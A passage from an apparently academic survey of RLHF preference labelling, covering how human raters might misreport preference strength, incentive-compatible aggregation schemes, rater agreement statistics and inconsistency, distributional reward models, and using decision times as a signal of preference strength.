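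These findings apply only partly to raters. A single voter has almost no chance of deciding a national election and so loses almost nothing by being honest, whereas a rater often provides the only label on a pair. Exaggerating about a pair is also very simple. Raters who wanted to steer a model might therefore exaggerate more than French voters did. But people with little at stake seem content to say what they think, and that probably describes most paid raters.

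### Binary labels can be manipulated too

Under majority rule, raters can't gain by misreporting their preferences when there are only two answers, but RLHF doesn't decide each pair separately. The reward model fits all the labels at once, so a label comparing B with C can change whether A scores above B. Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that raters may have an incentive to misreport because standard training ranks answers by their Borda score.

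Suppose three raters prefer A to B and B to C, two prefer B to C and C to A, and all five label every pair. B wins 7 comparisons, A wins 6 and C wins 2, so the reward model scores B highest. Now suppose two of A's supporters falsely label C as better than B. A still has 6 wins, but B drops to 5 and C rises to 4, so A scores highest. The two raters changed the result by reversing a preference, without overstating any. Unlike exaggerating on a scale, this requires them to know which answer is the main rival to their favorite.

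Raters can also distort the information about preference strength in binary labels. In the 60–40 example with β = 5, B wins most comparisons because members of the majority, who prefer A, often choose B. If a little over half of them chose A every time, A would win most comparisons. This would take little dishonesty, since they would only be choosing their preferred answer more consistently.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to binary labels, showing that standard RLHF becomes strategyproof as raters' errors disappear. In this analysis, the trained model chooses between two answers at random, in effect with the same frequencies as the raters, so a false label only makes the model less likely to choose the answer the rater prefers. The analysis assumes that utility is linear in an answer's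 features and that the model meets the same mix of questions in training and in use. The result does not hold for raters who make mistakes, and it does not cover a model that always gives the highest-scoring answer, as in the Borda example.

Keeping a separate reward model for each rater does not solve the problem. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with two raters and two features, here called directness and warmth. Rater 1 cares only about directness and rater 2 only about warmth. Answer A has 0.5 of each, while answer B has 0.75 of directness and no warmth. The developer estimates each rater's weights from binary labels and adds the utilities, which gives 1 for A and 0.75 for B. But if rater 1 labels pairs as though warmth were bad, with a weight of −1, the two raters' weights on warmth cancel. The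 totals are then 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the developer chooses B. Rater 1 gains 0.25 and rater 2 loses 0.5.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case a single strategic rater can reduce average utility almost to zero by pretending to care a lot about a feature that nobody cares about. They also find that with $k$ raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best average utility, which is a tenth for ten raters. They derive this from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Such a method has to follow one rater or choose between two fixed answers, and all the other raters may dislike the result.

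Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how much total utility a strategyproof method, random dictatorship, would lose on real preferences. In theory, it can lose nearly all of it if a few people care a great deal about something that most people mildly oppose. Their data covered kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and language model answers judged by 2,387 annotators. In all four cases, the method lost only a limited fraction of the best total utility because such lopsided disagreements did not arise. However, they estimated people's utilities from binary choices, which may have hidden some of the strongest preferences.

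*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists incentives and resistance to manipulation among the problems still unsolved in this area.

### Charging for influence

On an ordinary scale, raters can exaggerate without penalty. One way to discourage this is to charge each rater for the loss their report causes the others. In the opening example, let each point stand for a dollar. With honest reports, B wins. Without B's supporter, A would have won and the other two raters would have been $2 better off in total, so B's supporter pays $2 for a result they value at $3. If one of A's supporters reports $3 instead of $1, A wins. Without that rater, B would have won and the other two would have been $2 better off in total, so the exaggerator pays $2 for a result they value at $1.

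This is a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) adapt it to RLHF in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. Their raters divide 100% between the answers. In one example, one rater is 60–40 in favour of the first answer and all the others are 20–80. The developer takes the lowest percentage that anyone gives each answer and rescales these to add up to 100%. If everyone reports honestly, the result is 33–67. By claiming to be 87–13, the lone rater can change the result to 60–40, which matches their true opinion.

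The payment scheme of Park and colleagues works in four steps:

1. Each rater reports percentages.
2. The developer picks the compromise with the smallest total distance from all the reports.
3. For each rater, the developer works out what the compromise would have been without that rater.
4. The rater pays for the extra distance that their report has put between the others and the result.

A rater's own distance from the result plus the payment equals everyone's total distance minus an amount the rater cannot influence. The rater therefore wants the total distance to be as small as possible. The developer minimises the total calculated from the raters' reports, so an honest report ensures that this is the total the rater wants minimised.

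The scheme assumes that raters can trade off money against the model's behaviour, and somebody has to collect the payments. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could collect them through taxes, or that an AI company could adjust what it pays its raters. Groups of raters can also manipulate standard VCG. If both of A's supporters report $4, A wins and neither pays anything, because A would have won with only one of them.

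### Budgets and quadratic costs

A developer can replace money with credits that raters can spend only on their labels. But giving each rater 100 points to distribute isn't enough to keep them honest. Suppose a rater prefers one answer by 0.3 on the first pair and by 0.4 on the second, and each point has the same chance of changing either result. An honest rater would divide the points 43 to 57, but a rater trying to steer the result would put all 100 on the second pair, because they care more about that result.

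Quadratic voting changes the price. One vote costs 1 credit, two votes cost 4 and $v$ votes cost $v^2$. If $u_j$ is the gap on pair $j$, the rater's problem is

$$\max_{v}\;\sum_j u_j v_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j v_j^2=100,$$

and the solution is to make each $v_j$ proportional to $u_j$. The rater with gaps of 0.3 and 0.4 buys 6 votes on the first pair and 8 on the second, for 36 + 64 = 100 credits. Piling more votes onto one pair becomes steadily more expensive, so the rater does best by reporting the true ratio.

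According to *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024), Lalley and Weyl proved that, among rules that set a price for votes, only the quadratic one achieves the highest total utility. Their result requires everyone to agree on the chance that one more vote will change the outcome, which raters can hardly know for a reward model trained on hundreds of thousands of labels. Kaplow and Kominers (2017) doubt that ordinary voters would play the complicated equilibrium, and expect social and psychological forces to influence their votes more. Groups can again get around the rule, because ten votes cost one rater 100 credits, but ten cooperating raters can buy one each for 10 credits in total.

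Researchers have tested quadratic voting more in surveys than in elections. Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, compared it with Likert scales, which offer a row of options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A Likert scale lets people call everything very important, and Crowd Dynamics Lab's *In a nutshell* (2022) argues that adding more steps doesn't help, because respondents still don't have to make trade-offs. In two randomised experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, Cheng and colleagues (2021) found that when participants had enough credits, their quadratic answers matched their behaviour under real incentives more closely than Likert answers did. This suggests that a budget can improve measurement even when nobody is trying to steer the result.

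People also seem to like having a budget of points. In *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023), respondents voted once by ranking projects and once by distributing points. They gave the points ballot 7.63 out of 10 for letting them express their preferences, compared with 6.06 for the ranking, and 75% preferred the points ballot. But when choosing in general between a complex, accurate method and a simple, less accurate one, they leaned towards the simple one.

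Quotas would be easier for raters to understand. Kikuchi and Koriyama mention a 2007 result by Jackson and Sonnenschein that a group facing many independent copies of the same decision can come close to any efficient outcome by linking the decisions. For example, suppose a developer expects about a fifth of pairs to deserve "much better" and requires each rater to use that label on exactly a fifth of their pairs. A rater who exaggerates on one pair then has to understate a preference on another. Quotas suit RLHF because one person may label hundreds of pairs, but the developer must know the right fraction and give everyone a similar mix of prompts.

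Braverman's token scheme charges VCG prices. Braverman proves that if the rounds converge and nobody could have spent their tokens much better, nobody could have gained much by misreporting. One can check this condition after a run, but there is no general proof that the rounds will converge.

### Medians

Taking the median limits exaggeration without charging raters. Suppose five raters want the score gap between A and B to be −2, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The mean is 0.8, and the rater who wants 2 can bring it closer to 2 by reporting 3. The median is 1, and this rater cannot bring it closer to 2, because reporting 1 or more leaves it unchanged and reporting less lowers it. This argument assumes that each rater wants a particular gap. If raters only want their favourite to win, they still have no reason to exaggerate under the median, but its sign is then just a majority vote.

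Comparing two medians offers less protection. In Darlington's simulation, A's median rating was 2.326 and B's was 2.247 when everyone rated sincerely. The same six exaggerators raised B's median to 2.349, so B won. Of B's 40 supporters, 30 could have helped B by misreporting.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use medians in their own method, the "pessimistic median". They estimate each rater's weights on an answer's features and how uncertain those estimates are. They then take the median weight for each feature and choose the model that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. If three raters put weights of 0, 1 and 1 on warmth, the first rater can pull the average below zero by pretending to hate warmth, but the median stays at 1.

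Because the weights are only estimates, raters still have a small incentive to lie. It shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of labels per rater, so halving it takes four times as many labels. The proof also requires that utility is linear, that the labels cover the range of possible models well, and that the developer can adjust each feature independently. The last condition is hard to meet with text, since making an answer more detailed usually makes it longer. Like other medians, this one can also fail to reflect a minority's strong preferences.

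*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) settles for a weaker guarantee, a limit on how much a group can gain by misreporting.

### Who would want to steer the model

Paid raters working under guidelines have little to gain from exaggerating. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the raters for InstructGPT as an extension of the researchers. When selecting them, OpenAI tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Raters in that position have good reason to give the verdict they think the company expects rather than push their own tastes.

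For these raters, carelessness and conformity are more likely problems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payments that encourage truthful reports when nobody can check the answer, including rewards for agreement between raters. But paying for agreement can encourage a rater with an unusual taste to hide it.

Users and volunteers may use the model they are judging, so they have more of a motive to exaggerate. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that earlier work on incentives mostly assumed contracted professionals, and proposes filtering and weighting ordinary users' labels by signs of quality. Filtering could remove people who click at random, but a careful user who always picks the right answer and calls it "much better" might look like an excellent rater.

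Organised groups have the strongest motive to exaggerate, whether they want a model to favour their politics or their company's model to rank higher on a public leaderboard. Park and colleagues note that people may give extreme ratings online to pull the overall score towards their own view. On a scale from −3 to +3, each group member who exaggerates can cancel out three honest raters with slight preferences. A binary label reduces this to one, but doesn't limit the group's size. Exaggerating can also leave the groups themselves worse off. In earlier work on states and parties that vote as blocs, Kikuchi and Koriyama found that each bloc does best by giving all its weight to one option, although every bloc would be better off if none of them did.

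No published field evidence appears to show that raters have strategically misreported their preferences to steer a language model. Such misreporting would be hard to spot in existing datasets, because many people give extreme answers without trying to influence the result. A developer could test for it by truthfully telling a random half of its raters that training will use only which answer they choose, not how strongly they prefer it, and then checking whether their scores are less extreme than those of the other half.

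## How reliably raters report strength, and what their disagreement shows

Most paid raters have little reason to exaggerate, but even honest ratings can be inconsistent. Two people who feel the same way about a pair of answers may choose different points on a scale, and one person may choose different points on different days. A developer who trains on graded labels treats these differences as information about the answers.

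### How people use scales

Some people tend to pick the ends of any scale and others stay near the middle. Survey researchers call these habits extreme and middling response styles. On a scale from −3 to 3, a rater who favours the ends can count three times as much as one who feels just as strongly but never goes past −1 or 1.

In HelpSteer3, whole groups of raters may differ in this way. Scale AI's raters labelled the general, science and coding pairs, and their labels cluster near −2 and 2. Raters from another company, Translated, labelled the multilingual pairs, and their labels cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the models' answers were closer in quality. Neither explanation fits all the data. Scale AI's raters also labelled HelpSteer2, where the labels cluster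 around zero, and the coding prompts came from the same collection as the multilingual ones. Nobody can tell whether a 2 means the same thing to both groups unless they label the same pairs.

NVIDIA's written guidelines for HelpSteer2 probably make raters' labels more consistent by tying each step of the scale to a kind of fault. Raters should say "slightly better" when the difference is minor or a matter of personal preference, and only if both answers are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well. They should say "much better" when, for example, one answer is correct and the other is not. But under these rules the label depends more on NVIDIA's ranking of faults than on how much the rater cares. A rater who can't stand one answer's tone may have to call the other only "slightly better", while a correct answer is "much better" whether the other one gets a pub quiz date or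 a drug dose wrong.

The order of the answers may also affect ratings, mainly when the difference between the answers is small. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found that raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Most of this gap comes from "slightly better" ratings, which favoured the second answer in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%. Raters may favour whichever answer they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The helpfulness scores also favour the second answer by about the same amount, which fits either explanation. Showing each pair in both orders to different raters would distinguish the two explanations.

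### Ratings and comparisons

People's answers also depend on the form of the question. Psychologists showed in 1971 that people may choose option A over option B and still give B the higher number when they value each separately. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites this as evidence that people often construct a preference when somebody asks for it, from whatever considerations come to mind. Wang and colleagues review survey research which found that ratings and rankings describe people's overall preferences about equally well but capture different aspects of them. In one study from 2000, forced rankings separated items more finely than ratings did and produced fewer extreme scores.

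Most researchers who have studied both ratings and comparisons favour comparisons. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) cites four works that favour comparisons and one that favours ratings. Ratings are quick to give, but once several answers have the top mark, ratings can't show which of them is best. Fageot and colleagues propose collecting both. Their model treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary reference item, so it can fit both kinds of label together. In simulations with a fixed labelling budget, the mixture beat either format alone when the order of the best items mattered most and an algorithm directed the comparisons towards those items.

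Graded comparisons combine features of both formats. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of asking for a judgment in an experiment with 360 people. Participants guided software that summarised news articles or adjusted the colours of photographs. Some rated a single result on a slider, some chose between two results, and others rated or ranked several at once. In one ranking format, participants could also leave gaps between items to show how far apart the items were.

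Participants took longer per screen when they judged several items, but ranking took them no longer per item than choosing between two. They reported ties most often in the format that allowed gaps. In the summarising task, participants whose rankings could not include ties ticked "I don't know" significantly more often, which suggests that some of them meant "equal". NVIDIA's raters could choose neither a tie nor "I don't know", so some of their "slightly better" labels may be nearly random.

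Ou and colleagues recommend that format, but their evidence that it leads to better results is weak. The format did best on users' ratings and on the software's estimate of what users wanted, both of which depend on the interface. Satisfaction with the summaries did not differ significantly between the formats with two or more items, and neither did most measures of overlap with a summary written by a person.

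### When the two formats conflict

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate single answers by Alpaca-7B, a small language model, from 1 to 7. Separately, people picked the better of two answers or called them equal. The ratings and comparisons led to different verdicts on 59% of 500 pairs.

The two formats conflict less than this figure suggests. In 45% of pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, which is unsurprising, since people gave many answers the top mark. The formats gave opposite winners in 14% of pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both gave a winner.

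Bansal and colleagues collected the marks and the comparisons independently, and their discussion of individual cases suggests that different people provided them. Some of the conflict is therefore ordinary disagreement between people. When they checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, they found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the marks against the comparisons by the same rule gives about 63%. On this rough comparison, agreement was no lower between the two formats than between people using the same format.

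In HelpSteer2, the same raters marked each answer's helpfulness and reported how strongly they preferred one answer, and the two kinds of label agreed much better. Wang and colleagues found that the helpfulness marks differed by three or four points in 93.4% of strong preferences, and by one point in 58.0% of slight preferences. But raters marked both answers just before comparing them, so they could easily keep their labels consistent. The agreement does not show whether they would give the same labels a week later.

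### What agreement statistics measure

NVIDIA measures agreement between its raters with a version of Cohen's κ that penalises the square of each disagreement:

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}.$$

Here $D_{\text{observed}}$ is the average squared difference between two raters' labels for the same pair of answers, and $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the average squared difference between labels matched at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

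For the raw HelpSteer2 comparisons, Wang and colleagues report a κ of 0.489, which they call moderate. They then kept the three closest labels for each pair and dropped the pair if those still differed by more than two points. This raised κ to 0.843, and removing the pairs that averaged to zero raised it to 0.878. For HelpSteer3, they report a κ of 0.890 after the first two steps.

We can learn little from these figures about agreement on strength, because squaring the differences makes κ depend mostly on direction. If raters always agreed on which answer was better but chose 1, 2 or 3 at random for the strength, the average squared difference would be 4/3, compared with 28/3 by chance, so κ would be 1 − 1/7, or 0.86. (It would be 0.77 if −1 and 1 counted as neighbouring steps.) If they instead agreed perfectly on strength but chose the direction at random, κ would be 0.

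The filter would also make random labels look reliable. At least three of any five raters will prefer the same answer, and those three labels can differ by at most two points, so a pair with five labels always passes. If three raters labelled everything at random, 28% of pairs would pass, and κ for those pairs would be about 0.8. The raw κ of 0.489 is therefore more informative than the filtered one.

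Other unfiltered labels show even less agreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a κ of 0.268 in MultiPref, where four raters judge each pair, and 0.389 in HelpSteer2, after inferring each rater's preference from the difference between the helpfulness marks of the two answers. NVIDIA's raters may have agreed more when they compared answers directly, but the scales differ too much for a strict comparison.

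### An audit of strong labels

If strength labels contain information, another rater should be more likely to agree with a strong preference than with a slight one. Khorasani and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer3 in September 2026. They took pairs with at least three labels, held one label out, and kept the case only if all the remaining raters preferred the same answer. They averaged the strengths those raters reported and checked whether the held-out rater preferred that answer too.

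| Average strength of the other raters | Held-out labels | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Khorasani and colleagues caution that the results apply only where the other raters were unanimous, so they do not mean that everyone agrees about strong preferences. The audit does not show that the steps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 are equal. It also cannot show whether a 3 reflects a larger difference between the answers or a prompt that is easier to judge.

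A more basic problem is that NVIDIA's filter guarantees both figures of 100%. The labels it leaves for each pair are all within two points of each other. If two raters choose 2 and the third prefers the other answer, their labels differ by at least three points, so this combination cannot appear in the data. A dissenting label can remain only if the other two raters both chose "slightly better".

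The counts fit this explanation exactly. If 2,349 unanimous pairs supplied three held-out labels each and 118 pairs with a dissenter supplied one each, the total would be 7,165, the number in the audit. Also, 118 is 3.65% of 3,236, and 3.65% is the share of held-out labels in the lowest group that disagreed.

The audit therefore cannot show whether strong preferences are more reproducible than slight ones. Repeating it on unfiltered labels would test this. Zhang and colleagues released individual labels for both their datasets, including labels that NVIDIA had filtered out of HelpSteer2.

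### Asking for a price

Asking raters for prices avoids the question of whether the steps of a scale are equal. Whitfill and Slocum had raters put the better answer on top and enter a price for the improvement. One high value, 6.34, was for replacing the text "#NAME?" with a proper list of common data structures. One low value, 0.13, was for the more formal and informative of two explanations of "nuclear family".

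Five people gave all of the more than 25,000 labels. Some were undergraduates and others were freelancers with experience of this kind of work. They earned about $15 an hour, plus bonuses for agreement. The raters estimated that adding a price made each comparison take 6 to 10% longer. If they are about right, asking for strength adds little time.

The dataset is less uniform than its description suggests. Some labels are prices, but for others, raters gave a reference improvement a value of 1 and valued other improvements relative to it. Whitfill and Slocum combined the two kinds of label to make the dataset larger, and divided each rater's values by that rater's standard deviation to put everyone on a common scale. This is the equal-variance convention from social choice theory, and its weakness applies here too. A rater who happened to receive more important prompts would have a larger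 standard deviation, so each of their labels would count for less.

The combined distribution is smooth and has a single peak. Whitfill and Slocum find this somewhat reassuring, but five raters with very different ideas of what matters could also produce a smooth combined distribution. Only one rater labeled each pair in the training data, so the main evidence about agreement comes from a small separate set. In that set, "congruence" between raters was about 67%, but it is unclear whether this means they chose the same answer or gave similar prices.

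The paper's strongest evidence that the prices are informative is still that the model trained on them predicted held-out prices with 56% lower error than the model trained on binary labels. But this test favours the first model, because it was trained to minimise squared error on prices, while the other was trained only to tell the better answer from the worse one.

Part of the advantage may come from the size of the predictions. Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the prices to match the typical spread of Bradley–Terry scores, but this does not make the test fair. Suppose the prices and the binary-trained model's score gaps both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.2. The mean squared error is then 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6. Shrinking every gap to a fifth of its size reduces the error to 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, which is 40% lower, although the smaller gaps contain no new information. Of the two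 models, only the one trained on prices learns to make this adjustment.

If the spreads are equal and the correlation is positive, shrinking alone can remove at most half of the error, so some of the 56% reduction probably comes from real information. A fairer test would compare the two models' correlations with the prices, or first rescale the binary-trained model's gaps using a separate set of prices.

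Bansal and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 64 answers, and also found that the results depended on how people judged them. When people compared answers, a reward model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and one trained on ratings improved it by 5.3. When people rated answers, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5 for the one trained on ratings.

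Whitfill and Slocum defend their use of hypothetical prices by noting that experimental economists often find little difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. Overstated prices would matter for training if raters overstated some kinds more than others, but overstating every price by the same percentage would leave the ranking of models unchanged. Raters might, for example, overstate what they would pay to correct a stranger's medical advice, because offering $20 costs them nothing and offering 50 cents might feel callous. The prompts also came from other people, so each price is partly a guess at what the answer was worth to whoever asked.

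A better check is whether a rater's prices predict the same rater's choices between packages of changes. Whitfill and Slocum's small experiment, which used models that differ on three prompts, suggests they do.

### Weak preferences and split opinions

Raters can also disagree when they all report their preferences accurately. Suppose four raters label one pair of answers +1, +1, −1 and −1, and another pair +3, +3, −3 and −3. The choice of answer hardly matters for the first pair, but either answer in the second would badly disappoint half of the raters. Neither the average, which is zero for both pairs, nor a count of votes shows this difference.

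Zhang and colleagues looked for split pairs among about 10,000 pairs from MultiPref and 12,000 from HelpSteer2. They called a pair split if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were split. Raters strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. These strong disagreements made up more than half of the splits in HelpSteer2, where a difference of at least two marks counted as a strong preference.

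The totals alone don't show that people have different tastes, because mistakes can also split pairs. One dissenter out of four is enough to split a pair, so if each rater independently picked the wrong side 10% of the time, about 34% of pairs would be split by accident. Telling real differences from mistakes requires knowing why raters disagreed. Zhang and colleagues read samples of split pairs from each dataset and assigned causes, often more than one to a pair.

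| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, with over 75% involving matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. That seems plausible, but it rests on their own reading of the pairs. When three of them independently classified the same 50 pairs from each dataset, they agreed moderately (κ just under 0.6). They could also have missed a subtle error that only one rater noticed and attributed the disagreement to a more visible difference, such as length.

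Raters can also disagree because they understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each could apply their own meaning consistently and report strength accurately. The developer should then rewrite the question, because averaging the labels would mix three different measurements.

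Standard reward models largely miss these splits. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict the average helpfulness mark of each answer in HelpSteer2. It scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on a winner, and 0.86 apart when most of them called a tie. When raters strongly preferred opposite answers, the gap was 1.34, closer to that for an agreed winner than to that for a tie. In MultiPref, a language model acting as judge picked a winner about as often when raters were split (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed on one (73.1%).

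### Learning a spread as well as a score

A reward model could represent disagreement among raters if it predicted a range of opinions about each answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), by Siththaranjan and colleagues, describes the problem as "hidden context", which is anything that affects raters' judgments but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a rater's own taste. It proposes learning a distribution of utilities for each answer. If the distribution is wide, the developer knows that hidden context may be affecting raters' judgments. The developer can also train the language model to avoid answers that some people would find very bad, even if their average utility is high.

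Zhang and colleagues built a version that uses strength labels. Each answer has a mean score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and a rater's preference is a draw from

$$r_A-r_B\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\;\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big).$$

The correlation $\rho$ allows for raters who judge similar answers alike, and during training it rises with the share of raters who called a tie. A draw counts as a tie if its absolute value is below 0.5, a slight preference if it is between 0.5 and 1.5, and a strong preference if it is above 1.5. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations so that the predicted shares of ties, slight preferences and strong preferences match those among the raters.

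Suppose the two answers in a pair have the same mean score. If the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of raters will call a tie. If it is 3, only 13% will, while 31% will strongly prefer A and another 31% will strongly prefer B. If each rater had to choose one answer, the split would be 50–50 in both cases. Strength labels can therefore distinguish indifference from disagreement, even if no two raters mean exactly the same thing by "much better".

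The trained models were only moderately good at identifying pairs of answers that divided raters. Zhang and colleagues compared randomly chosen pairs that had strong preferences on both sides with randomly chosen pairs on which raters agreed. They measured how often a model ranked the first kind as more divisive. Guessing gives 50%. Standard reward models scored between 40% and 49%, while the model with means and standard deviations scored 61.5% on MultiPref and 58.2% on HelpSteer2. It was as accurate as the standard models at picking the answer that raters preferred.

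An earlier training method for such models ignores ties and strength. It scored 54.9% and 57.3% and was much less accurate at picking the preferred answer. The strength labels may have helped, but Zhang and colleagues also changed the loss and added the correlation, so the comparison does not isolate the labels' effect.

A bell curve also describes two opposed camps poorly, because it puts most people in the middle. Another of their models predicts the share of raters who will give each mark from 1 to 5, so it can represent a group at each end. It scored 64.8% on HelpSteer2, the best result there, but its accuracy on preferences was slightly lower.

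### Labels without a settled preference

A wide spread of labels could also come from people who have no stable opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine labels. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were nearly unrelated, because these people had no opinion but answered anyway.

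The clearest cases of inconsistent rating in AI feedback come from PRISM, where some participants rated the same answer more than once. One participant gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues compared 683 pairs of ratings, each pair given by one participant to nearly identical material, and found that the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs.

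The researchers looked closely at 44 of these inconsistent cases, in which the prompt and answer were exactly the same both times. They judged that the participant had no real preference in 25 of them and had constructed a preference on the spot in 14. For instance, one participant read the same neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model twice and scored it 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classified the cases themselves, and a score may also depend on what else the participant had just read.

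Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. When two prompts asked for essentially the same thing in different words, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% differed by more than 30. One person scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

The less consistent raters also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. The scale itself could produce part of this pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering for consistency may therefore keep strict raters and remove lenient ones, even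 if the lenient ones are just as reliable.

These findings concern scores for single items, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. The argument applies most to subjects such as politics, harm and emotional support. Developers can't count on strength labels to warn them when a rater has no settled view on these subjects. Such a rater might stay near the middle of the scale, but the participant who greeted the chatbot three times used almost the whole scale.

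It also makes split pairs harder to interpret. If half of the raters prefer the longer answer today and a different half would prefer it tomorrow, the split doesn't reflect lasting differences between raters, and tailoring answers to individual users would not help. Developers could check for this by asking each rater to judge a few pairs twice, some days apart and with the answers in the opposite order. If one person's two labels differ as much as labels from two different people, the split has little to do with who the raters are. Ghafouri and colleagues note that most widely used datasets lack the repeated items needed for this check.

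## Strength obtained without a rating scale

Raters use scales differently, and some have no settled view to record. A developer who distrusts scales can look for signs of strength that raters don't have to report, such as how quickly they decided. The developer can also ask raters which of two preferences is stronger, or have a model estimate strength from existing labels.

### Fast decisions and strong preferences

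Psychologists often model a choice between two options as a random walk. In this drift-diffusion model, evidence for A pushes a running total up, evidence for B pushes it down, and noise pushes it in either direction. The person chooses A when the total reaches a threshold $h$ and B when it reaches $-h$. On average the total moves towards the better option at a speed equal to the utility gap $g$, so a large gap leads to a quick decision.

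Without the times, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The chance of choosing the better option is $\sigma(2hg)$, so $2h$ plays the part of β. The average decision time is $\frac{h}{g}\tanh(hg)$, or $h^2$ when the options are equally good. With $h=1$:

| Utility gap | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
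| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

When the gap grows from 2 to 4, the choice rate hardly changes, but the decision time halves. In theory, decision times are therefore most informative about strong preferences, which binary labels measure worst.

Recorded times also depend on things other than strength of preference. Long answers take longer to read, and raters often make up their minds while reading, so it is hard to tell when deciding begins. More careful raters have a higher threshold for deciding. A rater whose threshold is twice as high takes four times as long over equally good answers and about twice as long over very unequal ones. *ResponseRank* lists fatigue, boredom and pay as other influences, and cites evidence that people sometimes deliberate longest between options they value highly. Raters who knew that fast choices counted for more could also click faster on purpose.

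Even perfectly recorded decision times might not show how much the difference between two answers matters. Raters can reject an obvious spelling mistake as quickly as obviously dangerous medical advice. Under the model's assumptions, evidence builds up quickly because one answer is much better, but it may build up quickly because the difference is easy to see.

### Ranking the comparisons

The method in *ResponseRank*, published in December 2025, tries to avoid the differences between people by using only the order of the times within a group:

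1. Group the comparisons by rater, and by text length if that seems to matter.
2. Sort each group from the fastest decision to the slowest. Any other sign of strength, such as agreement between raters, can replace speed.
3. Add an anchor with a strength of zero at the bottom of each ranking.
4. Train the reward model to make these rankings as probable as possible.

The last step uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer rankings. Write $s_i$ for the score gap between the preferred and the rejected answer in comparison $i$. For a group of three comparisons, the probability of the ranking is

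$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{s_3}}{e^{s_3}+1}.$$

Each fraction is the chance that the next comparison in the ranking beats everything below it. The 1 in each denominator is the anchor's term, $e^0=1$.

Suppose a rater made three choices in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds. If the reward model gives them score gaps of 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5, the ranking from fastest to slowest has a probability of 16%. Reversing the order of the gaps lowers the probability to 4%, so training favours the first order. The Bradley–Terry loss is the same for both orders because it adds up the same three terms. A rater who takes twice as long over every choice produces the same ranking, so a rater's overall speed has no effect on it.

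With only one comparison in the group, the formula becomes

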